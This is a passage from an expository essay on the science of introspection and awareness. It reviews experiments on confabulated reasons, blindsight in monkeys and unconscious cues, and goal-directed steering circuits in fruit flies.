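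In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, then asked him to choose related pictures. His left hand chose a shovel and his right hand chose a chicken. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He almost certainly chose the shovel because of the snow, but the hemisphere that controlled his speech had received only the picture of the claw.

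Later work has complicated the view that the two hemispheres are isolated from each other in split-brain patients. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues described two such patients who could report with either hand that a shape had appeared, and where, on either side of their vision, though they could not compare shapes across the two sides. P.S. may therefore have had some inkling of what was on the left, but his mention of the chicken shed suggests he did not know that it was snow.

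The experiment shows that P.S.'s spoken explanation for choosing the shovel differed from the cause of his choice, but it does not show whether anyone was aware of that cause. His right hemisphere may have supported awareness of the snow even though he could not put it into words, as researchers who think the operation creates two subjects would say.

### Explaining a choice they did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues obtained similar explanations from people with intact brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

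People noticed the swap immediately on only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including the swaps they claimed afterwards to have noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. Even when people had unlimited time to choose between two faces that looked little alike, they caught no more than 27% of the swaps as they happened. These figures are probably too high, because people who catch one swap will watch for the next.

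Raters who did not know which explanations were for swapped faces found them as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some people mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so it cannot have been why they picked her. Others gave a reason that fitted only the original face, such as her smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn, so their original choice still affected what they said.

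Johansson told The Psychologist that the interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that people had noticed the swaps but were too polite to mention them. The effect extends beyond faces to tastes and smells. In an experiment that Hall (2010) describes, people detected no more than a third of these swaps overall, and no more than half even when the researchers replaced cinnamon-apple with bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that, across the wider literature, many people miss such swaps even when researchers account for attention, engagement and social effects.

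Choice blindness is weaker evidence about intentions than it seems. The participants intended to point to the face they found more attractive, and nothing suggests that they were wrong about that. They lost track of which face they had chosen. When people are holding a photograph and are asked why they chose it, they naturally look at it to answer. Johansson and colleagues mention a more radical reading, that explanations for unswapped faces are also suspect because they are so similar to those for swapped faces. But an explanation based on memory could sound the same as one based on the photograph, so we can't infer from the similarity how often people make up their reasons when nobody has swapped anything.

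### Do we infer our reasons as an observer would?

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) argued that we often explain our own behaviour by judging which causes would be plausible, as an observer could, rather than by consulting any memory of what produced it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue this work in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*.

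In their best-known example, they asked 52 people in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, such as "ocean-moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. The pairs raised the average share of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had answered "Tide", students typically said that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

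The most direct test of the theory was an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities, then said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed what the effects would be. The researchers could calculate the actual effects by comparing the ratings of women who had and had not read each fact.

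| Rating | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The participants agreed closely with the observers, whether the participants were right or wrong. They were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that good academic credentials ought to count, but the observers were equally accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is not evidence of introspection if an observer could have given the same report.

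#### Replies to Nisbett and Wilson

The correlations in the table are less reliable than they appear. Each compares averages for only five facts, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages can also hide accurate reports. If the spilled coffee made half the women like the applicant more and the other half like her less, and each woman correctly reported how it affected her, the average effect and the average report would both be near zero. Critics soon argued that the statistical tests were inappropriate, and a reanalysis of this experiment found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own mental processes.

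People may also have been right about causes that the experimenters did not ask about. Without the word pairs, 10% of students gave the target answer, and with them 20% did, so about half of the students who gave it with the pairs would have given it anyway. For them, "My mother uses Tide" may be a true explanation. It may be partly true for the rest, because the word pairs could have added to the effect of already knowing the brand. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their cues may often have been necessary but not sufficient, so that people could correctly name something else as more important. They also accept that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

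*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) challenges the conclusions that philosophers and psychologists have drawn from the stocking experiment. It argues that introspection about a decision should concern the process of deciding, whereas the sceptics test whether people know what caused that process. It also argues that the sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings and chose the last pair because it seemed the best, without knowing that its position made it seem so. She would then have some knowledge of how she decided, but her claim about the fabric would still be wrong, since all four pairs were the same.

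The accuracy of reports also depends on when and how people are asked. Nisbett and Wilson expected reports to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget what was present and supply a plausible cause instead. They noted that because they had questioned people seconds or minutes later, their studies could not show that people are never accurate. To test that, researchers would have to interrupt the mental process, tell people to attend to it, or coach them in introspection.

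In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with swapped faces, but for some choices an interviewer guided participants in describing how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. The guidance may have helped them remember the face as well as the decision, but either way, reports that are poor under casual questioning can improve a great deal with guidance.

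Probing can also suggest an answer to the person being questioned. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and within 45 seconds they typically thought of making a pendulum. When questioned persistently, slightly less than a third of them mentioned the hint. Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of these participants said that the twirling had helped and that the swinging cord had not.

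### Measuring how reliable a report is

People's reports of their intentions still have some value. Nisbett and Wilson were mainly concerned with what influences a judgement or choice, and they allow that a person may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention when an observer does not. The shoppers knew they were trying to pick the best stockings, and the patients in Fornia's study knew they were trying to move the handle. People seem less reliable when they report why they formed an intention, or whether their body carried it out.

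A report is evidence that one process in the brain produces about another, so we have to measure its reliability for each kind of question by comparing it with a cause we have established some other way. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers is useful here too. Suppose researchers interrupted N.S. and she correctly named her next movement 60% of the time. They could give an observer the list of her earlier movements, tell him that she was trying not to repeat herself, and ask him to guess the next one. If he also scored 60%, her answers would not show that she had access to the plan in her parietal cortex, since she could have worked them out in the same way. If he scored 40%, she would probably know something about the plan that he did not.

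## Can monkeys and people act on perceptions and expectations they are not aware of?

Monkeys cannot tell us what they see, so researchers have to train them to report it in some other way. But a monkey that points correctly to a light may still not be aware of it. People with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, can lose conscious vision on one side. If a researcher makes them guess where a light has appeared on that side, many point to it far more accurately than chance, while insisting that they see nothing. This is called blindsight.

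To tell the two apart, researchers teach the monkey a response that means "nothing there", such as pressing a square whenever no light appears. If the monkey presses the square after a light has appeared, it is treating the light as absent, much as a patient does by saying "I saw nothing".

### Blindsight in monkeys

In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published an experiment on rhesus macaques that had lost V1 in one half of the brain. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the two tasks. In the localisation task, a light flashed in one of the four corners of a screen, and the monkey earned a reward by touching that corner. The monkeys were right more than 90% of the time, even on the side where a person with the same damage would report seeing nothing. In the detection task, some trials had no flash, and the monkey had to touch a large white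 square on those trials. When a light flashed on the affected side, the monkeys touched the white square.

Cowey and Stoerig concluded that the monkeys had no visual experience on that side. People with blindsight later showed a similar pattern on the same task, which makes it more plausible that the white square meant "I see nothing" to the monkeys too.

Allen-Hermanson finds the result odd even if the monkeys did have blindsight. Touching the light would still have earned them a reward, and they had shown that they could do it. He conjectures that their conscious judgement that nothing was there suppressed the impulse to touch the light. Human patients also rarely use their blindsight spontaneously, and researchers have to coax them into guessing. If he is right, a network can represent a target's position and still fail to produce an action when the animal consciously judges that nothing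 is there.

#### Did the monkeys see the lights but fail to notice them?

Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly (2006) objected that the monkeys may have seen the lights in the localisation task but missed them in the detection task. The detection task has a longer rule, which is to touch what flashes or, if nothing flashes, to touch the white square. Remembering this rule may take up working memory and narrow attention, and people with narrowly focused attention can miss things in plain view.

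Allen-Hermanson accepts that this undermines Cowey and Stoerig's method, but he doubts that the monkeys had a problem with attention. In primates, spatial attention depends heavily on the parietal cortex. People with one kind of parietal damage can recognise a single object but cannot point to it, which is nearly the reverse of blindsight. The monkeys also failed to recognise fruit or model snakes on the affected side, though a snake should attract a monkey's attention more than a flash of light.

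He proposes an experiment in which a monkey could give two conflicting answers about one stimulus. Before surgery, the monkey would learn to touch a green square if anything appeared and a red square if nothing did. It would then learn to touch the part of the green square marked with the shape it had seen, X or O. After surgery, the researchers would flash an X on the affected side. A monkey that had merely missed the X would choose at random between the X and O parts of the red square, whereas one with blindsight should tend to touch the X part, in effect reporting both that nothing was there and that it was an X. But the monkey would never have had to choose between the parts of the red square before, so if it chose at random, we would not know whether it lacked blindsight or had not understood the task.

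### Could the monkeys just have been cautious?

Another explanation is that the monkeys reported a light only when they were fairly sure they had seen one. Signal detection theory distinguishes between an observer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a light from no light, and their criterion, which is how much evidence they need before saying yes.

Suppose each trial gives a monkey some amount of evidence for a light. The evidence varies by chance, with an average of 0 when there is no light, an average of 2 when there is one, and a standard deviation of 1 either way. The monkey's sensitivity is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2. If the monkey reports a light whenever the evidence is above 1, it will detect 84% of the lights and report a light on 16% of the blank trials. If it raises this criterion to 2, it will detect only 50% of the lights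 and report one on about 2% of the blank trials, though its vision has not changed.

Now suppose the monkey has to indicate which of two places the light is in. It can pick the place with more evidence, so the criterion no longer matters, and it will be right 92% of the time. A cautious monkey can therefore score 92% at locating lights and 50% at detecting them, even though it has the same information in both tasks.

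Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, tested whether caution could explain the gap. They removed the left V1 of two Japanese macaques and waited for the monkeys' performance to recover. In the localisation task, a spot appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. The detection task used the same spots, but on some trials none appeared and the monkey had to keep its eyes still for 700 milliseconds. The monkeys did both tasks in the same session, whereas Cowey and Stoerig had run theirs months apart. Yoshida and Isa also left out the white square, which might have drawn the monkeys' gaze to their normal side in the earlier experiment.

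The researchers also showed very faint spots on the normal side to find out whether any weak stimulus would produce the same gap. In this test, a spot appeared in 30% of the detection trials.

| Spot | Monkey | Located correctly | Detection expected from this | Actually detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, affected side | T | 93.8% | 87.6% | 50.6% |
| Bright, affected side | A | 92.4% | 84.8% | 58.3% |
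| Faint, normal side | T | 83.3% | 66.6% | 70.0% |
| Faint, normal side | A | 91.2% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The expected figures allow for lucky guesses. If a monkey locates 94% of the spots, it probably perceived about 88% of them and guessed on the other 12%, getting half of those right.

The percentages in the top two rows are much like those of the cautious monkey in the example, so they do not rule out caution on their own. Yoshida and Isa therefore varied how often a spot appeared. The monkeys became more willing to look for a spot when spots were common and more cautious when they were rare. With more than 10,000 trials, the researchers could plot correct detections against false alarms at many criteria and estimate sensitivity separately from caution. On the affected side, both monkeys were significantly less sensitive when detecting spots than when locating them. With faint spots on the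 normal side, there was no significant difference.

So caution does not explain the gap. The comparison with faint spots also weakens Mole and Kelly's objection, because if the longer rule had narrowed the monkeys' attention, they should have missed more faint spots too.

Hampton notes in *Animal consciousness* that suitable changes to a visual display can also separate localisation from detection in people and monkeys with intact brains. Andersen, Basile and Hampton published the monkey study, which tested five animals, in 2014. Yoshida and Isa did not find this separation when they only made the spots fainter, so it may depend on how researchers make a stimulus hard to see.

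#### What a monkey's "no" tells us

The monkeys could still detect spots on the affected side better than chance. Yoshida and Isa offer two interpretations. The monkeys may have guessed that a spot was there without being aware of it, or they may have had what some patients describe as a feeling that something is happening, without seeing a shape or colour. Yoshida and Isa lean towards a complete absence of awareness because the monkeys' spots were stationary. G.Y., a much-studied man with blindsight, showed the gap between detecting and locating with stationary stimuli but not with moving ones, which can produce the vague feeling. But this is an extrapolation from one man, and Yoshida and Isa say they cannot decide between the interpretations.

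They also concede that, for a monkey, the response is a decision about how to get juice. G.Y. was biased towards "no" when he reported whether he had seen something. The monkeys were biased towards "yes" on the affected side, although the bias was statistically clear in only one of them. G.Y.'s bias disappeared when researchers told him to guess if he was unsure, which made his task more like the monkeys'. A monkey's "no" may therefore mean that it wouldn't bet on a stimulus being there, rather than that it saw nothing.

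Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects more generally that a perceptual decision could occur without any experience. The objection is made about an experiment by Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert, in which crows had to indicate whether a faint stimulus had appeared. The crows learned which response to give only from a coloured cue after a delay, so they had to decide whether they had seen the stimulus before they knew how to answer. Neurons that encoded the decision were therefore not just preparing a movement. Gutfreund praises this design but argues that what the neurons encoded was still a perceptual decision, which does not establish that the crows experienced the stimulus.

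His objection matters less if we are asking about access. Yoshida and Isa's monkeys could use visual information to direct their eyes to a spot, but were much less able to use it to decide whether there was a spot. That is evidence of limited access, whatever the monkeys experienced. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* distinguishes research that assumes monkeys are conscious, and uses them to learn about human consciousness, from research that tries to establish whether they are conscious. Blindsight experiments are more convincing as the first kind, in which we grant that a monkey is aware of lights on its normal side and ask whether it is also aware of lights on the other side.

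A monkey's behaviour after it responds can also provide evidence of whether it was aware. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, monkeys without V1 on one side moved their eyes around a screen to find a hidden area. Finding it triggered a visual signal that a reward was coming. If the signal appeared on the normal side, they stopped searching. If it appeared on the affected side, it still helped them learn where the hidden area was, but they went on searching in and around it. A monkey that was aware of the signal and confident about it would have had no reason to continue, so these monkeys may have been unaware of it, or aware of something but unsure what it was.

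### A cue that points the wrong way

Ben-Haim, Dal Monte and colleagues (2021), in *Unfolding Conscious Awareness from Non-Conscious Perception in Non-Human Animals*, looked for a similar split in healthy monkeys. They also tested 36 people, who saw two treasure chests on a screen. A star flashed at one chest, and the reward was always in the other. The star was easy to see in one condition, but in the other a second image masked it after 17 or 33 milliseconds. People who did not know about the star reported that they had not seen it when it was masked.

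People who saw the star soon learned to choose the opposite chest. Those who did not see it did worse than chance (p = 0.021), because the star drew them towards the wrong chest. Rhesus monkeys also learned the rule when the star was easy to see, but when it appeared only briefly, they chose correctly on just 43.5% of trials (p = 0.00018) and showed no sign of learning over hundreds of trials. The effect is modest. If the monkeys otherwise guessed at random, the star drew them to the wrong side on about 13% of trials.

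The researchers also measured how quickly people and monkeys looked at a target that appeared opposite a cue. Crump and Birch report in *Separating conscious and unconscious perception in animals* that the research involved four macaques and 145 people, and that the visible cues lasted 250 milliseconds. Both species found the target faster after a visible cue than after a cue that predicted nothing, but they were slower after a brief cue.

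The visible cue therefore led people and monkeys to expect the target on the other side, while the brief cue only drew their attention to its own location. This is evidence that monkeys can act on something they are probably unaware of seeing, but not that they can form an expectation without awareness. If anything, it suggests that this particular expectation needs awareness.

#### Was it awareness or the strength of the signal?

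A 250-millisecond cue is a much stronger signal than a 17-millisecond one, so it may be easier to learn from for reasons unrelated to awareness. Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to rule this out with people. When they told some participants about the brief cues partway through the experiment, many began to report seeing them and did nearly as well as people with visible cues, although the cues had not changed. In another version, participants who knew the rule from the start still did better than chance when they reported seeing the cue and worse than chance when they did not, so the difference was not only in how well they learned the rule.

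The researchers could not tell the monkeys about the cues, so the argument for monkeys depends on their similarity to people. Crump and Birch find the analogy persuasive for macaques but not for bees or crabs. They suggest varying the cue's length in small steps. If performance jumped at the same length, say about 50 milliseconds, in many different tasks linked to awareness in people, signal strength would be a less likely explanation.

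Hampton calls the experiments clever and well conducted but disputes that they show a double dissociation. A double dissociation requires two manipulations with complementary effects on two outcomes, whereas Ben-Haim and colleagues varied only the length of the cue and used only one test. His point stands even though the test had two versions, one with chests and one with eye movements, because both depended on the same rule. He also asks why looking away from a star should need consciousness when people can learn grammar and complicated motor skills without it.

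Some evidence suggests that people can use a predictive cue without being aware of it. In 1999, Robert Kentridge and colleagues showed G.Y. cues on his blind side that indicated where a target was likely to appear. Even when he was not aware of the cues, they could direct his attention to a place other than where they appeared. Brief cues failed to produce a similar expectation in Ben-Haim's participants. Kentridge's result comes from only one man, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can use what a cue predicts only when they are aware of the cue.

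Gutfreund objects that the argument about monkeys is circular. Ben-Haim and colleagues know that the test tracks awareness because people report being aware, then infer that monkeys are aware because the monkeys behave like people. A strong stimulus may enter working memory and help the animal override a reflex, with or without awareness. This circularity is a serious problem for proving that monkeys are conscious. If we already accept that they are, the human reports are reasonable evidence about which cues a monkey is likely to be unaware of.

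Ben-Haim and Chang acknowledge in the Yale Daily News article *Yale study explores visual consciousness in rhesus monkeys* that it is hard to "prove" that animals without language are conscious of what they see. They still regard the two modes of processing as strong evidence that visual awareness is not unique to humans.

### Expecting the next sound

Another approach is to record the brain's response when an expectation fails, which requires no action from the person or animal. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) did this with a test that creates two kinds of expectation. They played groups of five short sounds in which the first four were identical and the fifth either matched them (AAAAA) or differed (AAAAB).

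The B at the end of AAAAB breaks a local pattern, because it differs from the four sounds before it. But if nearly every group in a session is AAAAB, listeners come to expect the B. An occasional AAAAA then breaks the global pattern, although all its sounds are the same. To detect this, the brain has to track whole groups over many seconds.

When a sound broke the local pattern, people's auditory cortex responded early, even if they were busy with a visual task. When a group of sounds broke the global pattern, a later response spread across much of the brain, but only in people who were paying attention and noticed the violation. Among eight patients who could not communicate, only those who were conscious showed the global response. But someone who lacks this response may still be conscious, because healthy people who were distracted lacked it too.

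Lynn Uhrig and colleagues gave the test to macaques in a brain scanner. In awake monkeys, local violations activated auditory areas, and global violations activated a network that included prefrontal and parietal cortex. This resembles the human result, but the monkeys gave no report, so we can't say whether they noticed the global pattern. Attention seems to matter for monkeys as well. *Awareness and consciousness in humans and animals* describes an experiment in which monkeys showed brain responses about 200 and 300 milliseconds after an odd tone when they had to listen for it, but not when they had no task.

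The researchers then tested monkeys under anaesthesia. Ketamine abolished the global response and increasing doses of propofol progressively disrupted it, which is consistent with the view that global expectations need consciousness. But the local response, which should have survived, disappeared under propofol and moved to different brain areas under ketamine. The anaesthetics may have disrupted prediction in general, in which case losing the global response is weak evidence about the role of consciousness.

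#### Does the local response show an expectation?

Neurons respond less to a sound after it has been repeated several times. When a B follows four As, it may produce a larger response because the neurons tuned to B are not fatigued, even if the brain did not predict another A. Mélanie Strauss and colleagues (2015) gave the test to sleeping people. The global response vanished. Part of the local response remained, but a peak that the researchers attribute to prediction error disappeared. The remaining response may therefore reflect neural fatigue, which does not meet the definition of an expectation. Leaving out the fifth sound could test this, since fatigue alone should not produce a response to an unexpected silence.

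#### Global patterns in coma

The main contrary evidence comes from Athina Tzovara and colleagues (2015), who played the sounds to 24 people in a coma after their brains had been deprived of oxygen. The researchers trained a decoder to distinguish common from rare groups of sounds using EEG, and it did better than chance in 10 patients. Five of the 10 were sedated, mildly cooled and impossible to rouse at the time, so it is hard to argue that they were consciously listening.

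Lionel Naccache and colleagues replied that the patients' brains might have been detecting simpler statistics. If most groups are AAAAA, an occasional AAAAB breaks the global pattern, but it also contains a B, which is rare in that session. A brain that responds more strongly to rare sounds would distinguish the groups without tracking them as groups. A rare AAAAA in a session of mostly AAAAB is a better test because it contains no rare sound. A clear response to it in patients who could not be roused would be much stronger evidence of a global expectation without consciousness.

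### Which expectations run without awareness?

The best example of expectation without awareness is prediction over a fraction of a second in someone who is awake. A forward model keeps the world looking still when you move your eyes, and you probably also predict the next sound while attending to something else. You could notice the sounds if you tried, though, so the second example shows only that the prediction doesn't need attention. Given the results from sleep and anaesthesia, it is much less certain that either kind of prediction continues when someone is unconscious.

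Learned links between a signal and a reward may also work without awareness, because a signal on the affected side could train the monkeys' eye movements. But the monkeys kept searching, so the link did not seem to give them a usable belief that they had found the hidden area.

Expectations that depend on an arbitrary rule, or on a pattern that spans many seconds, usually appear only when people are aware of the relevant cue or pattern. G.Y. and the coma patients are possible exceptions. These expectations also require more attention and working memory, and in most of the experiments awareness varied along with attention, working memory or the strength of the signal.

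Researchers could separate awareness from signal strength by combining the two monkey experiments. Yoshida and Isa found that one of their monkeys located faint spots on the normal side about as well as bright spots on the affected side, but detected the faint ones much more often. Researchers could make both kinds of spot predict a target on the opposite side of the screen. If monkeys learned the rule only from the faint spots, awareness would explain the difference better than signal strength. If they learned it equally well from both, they would have formed an expectation from a cue that they often treated as absent.

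## Do invertebrate brains hold goals and prepare actions?

People and monkeys cannot show whether a network could acquire a goal in an animal that is not conscious. Insects and crustaceans are more useful because it is an open question whether they are aware of anything. Their nervous systems are also easier to study in detail. In fruit flies, researchers can find the same types of cell in every individual, trace the connections between them and switch chosen cells on with light.

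A hungry, slightly overheated fruit fly in a laboratory will often walk in one direction for hundreds of body lengths, a behaviour called menotaxis. Different flies choose different directions, apparently arbitrarily, and a fly knocked off course will often turn back to its original direction. An observer can only infer that the fly is trying to go that way, and this inference tells us little about what is in the fly's brain.

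### Where the fly is facing and where it is going

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, looked for a goal signal, which is activity that encodes where the animal is trying to go rather than where it is facing. They held flies in place on a small foam ball floating on air, so the flies could walk and turn while staying in one spot. A screen around the fly showed a vertical blue bar that moved as the fly turned, much as the sun would. Meanwhile, a microscope recorded the activity of two types of cell in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain.

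Researchers already knew that the first type, EPG cells, worked as a compass. At any moment, a patch of these cells is active, and this patch (or "bump") shifts as the fly turns. The second type, FC2 cells, also has a bump, which moves from side to side across a structure called the fan-shaped body. While a fly walks straight, both bumps stay roughly in place, and the fly is usually facing the way it is trying to go, so either bump could encode the heading or the goal.

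To separate the two, the researchers made the bar jump by 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, which simulated a sudden turn of the fly's body. The EPG bump moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 bump, on average, stayed in place. When the fly regained control of the bar, it turned back to its old course. The FC2 bump moved quickly at other times, so slowness does not explain why it stayed in place after the jump.

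This analysis used only trials in which the fly returned to within 30 degrees of its earlier heading, because a fly that didn't return might have changed its goal. This and other requirements left only 7% of the trials: 14 with EPG recordings and 17 with FC2 recordings. Choosing trials by the fly's later behaviour could bias the result, but when the researchers dropped the two strictest requirements and included 59% of the trials, the results were similar.

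#### Setting the fly's course with light

The FC2 bump might still reflect the goal without influencing where the fly goes. The researchers therefore gave FC2 cells a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to activate them at one of two places, about half the width of the fan-shaped body apart. If the position of the bump sets the goal, moving it halfway across should send the fly in roughly the opposite direction.

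Flies tended to settle on one heading when the laser was in the first position and on another when it was in the second. The two headings differed by 166 degrees on average, compared with the 173 degrees expected from the laser's positions. Flies without the protein did not switch between opposite headings in this way.

The same place in the brain corresponded to different directions in different flies. We would expect this if FC2 cells use the EPG compass, because each fly's compass has its own arbitrary "north". Activating FC2 cells in one place also reduced activity in FC2 cells elsewhere, especially those furthest away. This may limit the network to one goal at a time.

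The experiment resembles the one in which Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex of surgical patients and gave them a desire to move. The patients could describe the desire, but the only evidence from the fly was that it walked the other way.

### How the fly works out which way to turn

A fly with a goal to the east needs to turn right if it is heading north, but left if it is heading south. Its brain therefore has to compare the goal with the heading and convert the difference into a command for the legs. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, a map of the connections in this part of the brain, had already suggested that a third type of cell, PFL3, does this, directing turns towards a goal specified in the fan-shaped body.

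The fly has 24 PFL3 cells. Half send their output to the right side of the brain and half to the left, and on each side they connect to neurons that carry steering commands out of the brain. Mussells Pires and colleagues treat the cells as 12 pairs, with one right and one left cell in each column of the fan-shaped body. The two cells in a pair receive the same goal signal from FC2 cells, but their heading signals are shifted in opposite directions.

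Let H be the fly's heading and G its goal, both in degrees clockwise from north. Each column responds most to one goal direction, φ. The total input to a right cell is

x = cos(H + s − φ) + d cos(G − φ)

and the total input to its left partner is

x = cos(H − s − φ) + d cos(G − φ)

Here, s is the size of the shift and d is the strength of the goal signal relative to the heading signal. A right cell receives the most input when the goal is at φ and the fly is facing s degrees to the left of the goal, so it needs to turn right.

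If the cells simply passed this input on, the circuit would not work. Over the whole ring of columns, the positive and negative parts of each cosine cancel out, so the right cells and the left cells would both add up to zero wherever the fly was facing. Each cell therefore has to respond disproportionately when its heading and goal signals are both strong. Squaring is the simplest way to model this. For a right cell,

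x² = cos²(H + s − φ) + d² cos²(G − φ) + 2d cos(H + s − φ) cos(G − φ)

When we add this up over N evenly spaced columns, the first two terms come to N/2 and Nd²/2, which are the same for the left cells. The last term contains the comparison. It adds up to Nd cos(G − H − s) on the right and Nd cos(G − H + s) on the left. Subtracting the left total from the right gives

right − left = 2Nd sin(s) sin(G − H)

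The sine is positive when the goal is to the fly's right and negative when it is to the left, so the fly can steer by turning towards the side with more activity. The shift s affects only how strongly the fly turns, so the direction is the same across the range of estimates for s, from 48 degrees, which best fitted the recordings, to about 90 degrees in the connectome paper.

#### A worked example

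Suppose the goal is due east, at 90 degrees. Mussells Pires and colleagues estimated d at 0.63, and their wiring analysis gave an average shift of 67.5 degrees. With these values and 12 columns, right minus left is about 14 sin(G − H), in arbitrary units.

| Heading | Right cells | Left cells | Right minus left | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 15.9 | 3.8 | 12.1 | right |
| 90° (facing the goal) | 11.3 | 11.3 | 0 | none |
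| 120° | 7.4 | 14.4 | −7.0 | left |
| 260° | 4.3 | 6.7 | −2.4 | left |
| 270° (facing away) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | none |
| 280° | 6.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 | right |

A fly heading at 30 degrees turns right, and the turning signal shrinks as the fly approaches its goal of 90 degrees. If it overshoots to 120 degrees, it turns back to the left. The fly therefore corrects small errors around the goal.

The two sides also balance when the fly faces directly away from its goal, at 270 degrees, but this balance is unstable. If the fly drifts to 260 degrees, the circuit turns it left, and if it drifts to 280, the circuit turns it right. Either turn takes the fly further from 270 and the short way round to its goal.

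Squaring is a simplification, because a real cell cannot fire more as its input becomes more negative. Adding a constant to every input would solve this without changing the difference between the two sides. Mussells Pires and colleagues fitted a curve to their recordings that stays near zero for weak inputs and then rises steadily. With this curve and the angles from the wiring, their model settles at a heading that matches the goal almost exactly, with a standard deviation of 0.06 degrees.

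In recordings from single PFL3 cells, the model also accounts for 95% of the variation in average firing at different headings and goals, but only about 30% of the moment-to-moment variation. When PFL3 activity rose on the right, flies turned right about 100 milliseconds later. Activating PFL3 cells on one side with light made flies turn to that side, while activating a similar-looking cell type did not. On 8% of trials the fly did not respond to the PFL3 cells either, so other parts of the nervous system can probably block the command.

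#### What happens when the fly faces the wrong way

In the model, a fly that faces almost directly away from its goal turns very slowly. At 260 degrees, the signal is only a fifth as strong as at 30 degrees, even though the fly has much further to turn. Engineers have the same problem with motors that keep a device such as an antenna pointed at a target, and call it false nulling. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, looked for it in flies by making the scene jump by 180 degrees. The flies turned at least as fast as they did after a 90-degree jump, so something besides the PFL3 cells must have been helping.

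They explain this with a related type of cell, PFL2, which receives nearly the same inputs but with the heading shifted by 180 degrees. If we add that shift to the squared model and change nothing else, the total for these cells is 0.8 when the fly faces its goal and 15.9 when it faces away. Recordings from 33 flies showed the same pattern, with PFL2 activity lowest near the goal and highest opposite it.

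Each PFL2 cell sends its output to both sides of the brain, so it can't set the direction of a turn. When Westeinde and colleagues activated PFL2 cells chemically, flies did turn, but often in an unpredictable direction, and those that were walking forwards stepped backwards. The researchers propose that PFL2 cells amplify the difference produced by the PFL3 cells. This would let the fly turn quickly when it is far off course and gently when it is nearly on course, so that it doesn't keep overshooting.

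Westeinde and colleagues also noticed that flies did not always keep to their course with the same persistence. Sometimes a fly corrected one jump and ignored the next three. The voltage in the PFL2 and PFL3 cells changed more when a fly on a steady course corrected a jump than when a wandering fly ignored one. They suggest that the brain can strengthen or weaken the inputs to these cells, perhaps so that the fly can pursue a valuable goal more vigorously or explore more freely.

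### Remembering where the wind came from

We don't know where the fly's goal comes from in menotaxis, so Mussells Pires and colleagues designed a task in which they could choose the goal. They blew air at the fly for 30 seconds from a fixed direction relative to the bar, and the fly turned to face the wind. Then they switched off the air and made the bar jump 180 degrees, so that a fly that kept walking straight would be going the wrong way.

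Flies typically turned round and went back toward the direction the wind had come from. Their accuracy improved when the same wind direction was repeated. The researchers tested six directions with each fly, and some flies followed all six.

When the researchers blocked the output of the EPG compass cells, flies still turned into the wind while it was blowing but no longer returned to that direction afterwards. This illustrates the difference between a reflex and a goal. A fly that feels wind on its left can turn left without knowing which way it is heading. To return to the wind's direction after the wind has stopped, it needs a memory of that direction and a compass to compare it with.

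Blocking PFL3 cells had a smaller effect, but the researchers could reach only about 10 of the 24. The flies followed between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer directions than control flies. This modest deficit is about what the model predicts when only some of the cells are missing.

### What happens in a crayfish before it starts to walk

The fly experiments concern where an animal goes once it is moving, while research on crayfish addresses how an animal starts moving. In *Readiness Discharge for Spontaneous Initiation of Walking in Crayfish*, Kagaya and Takahata (2010) recorded from brain neurons in crayfish that sometimes started walking on their own and sometimes walked in response to a mechanical stimulus, such as a touch.

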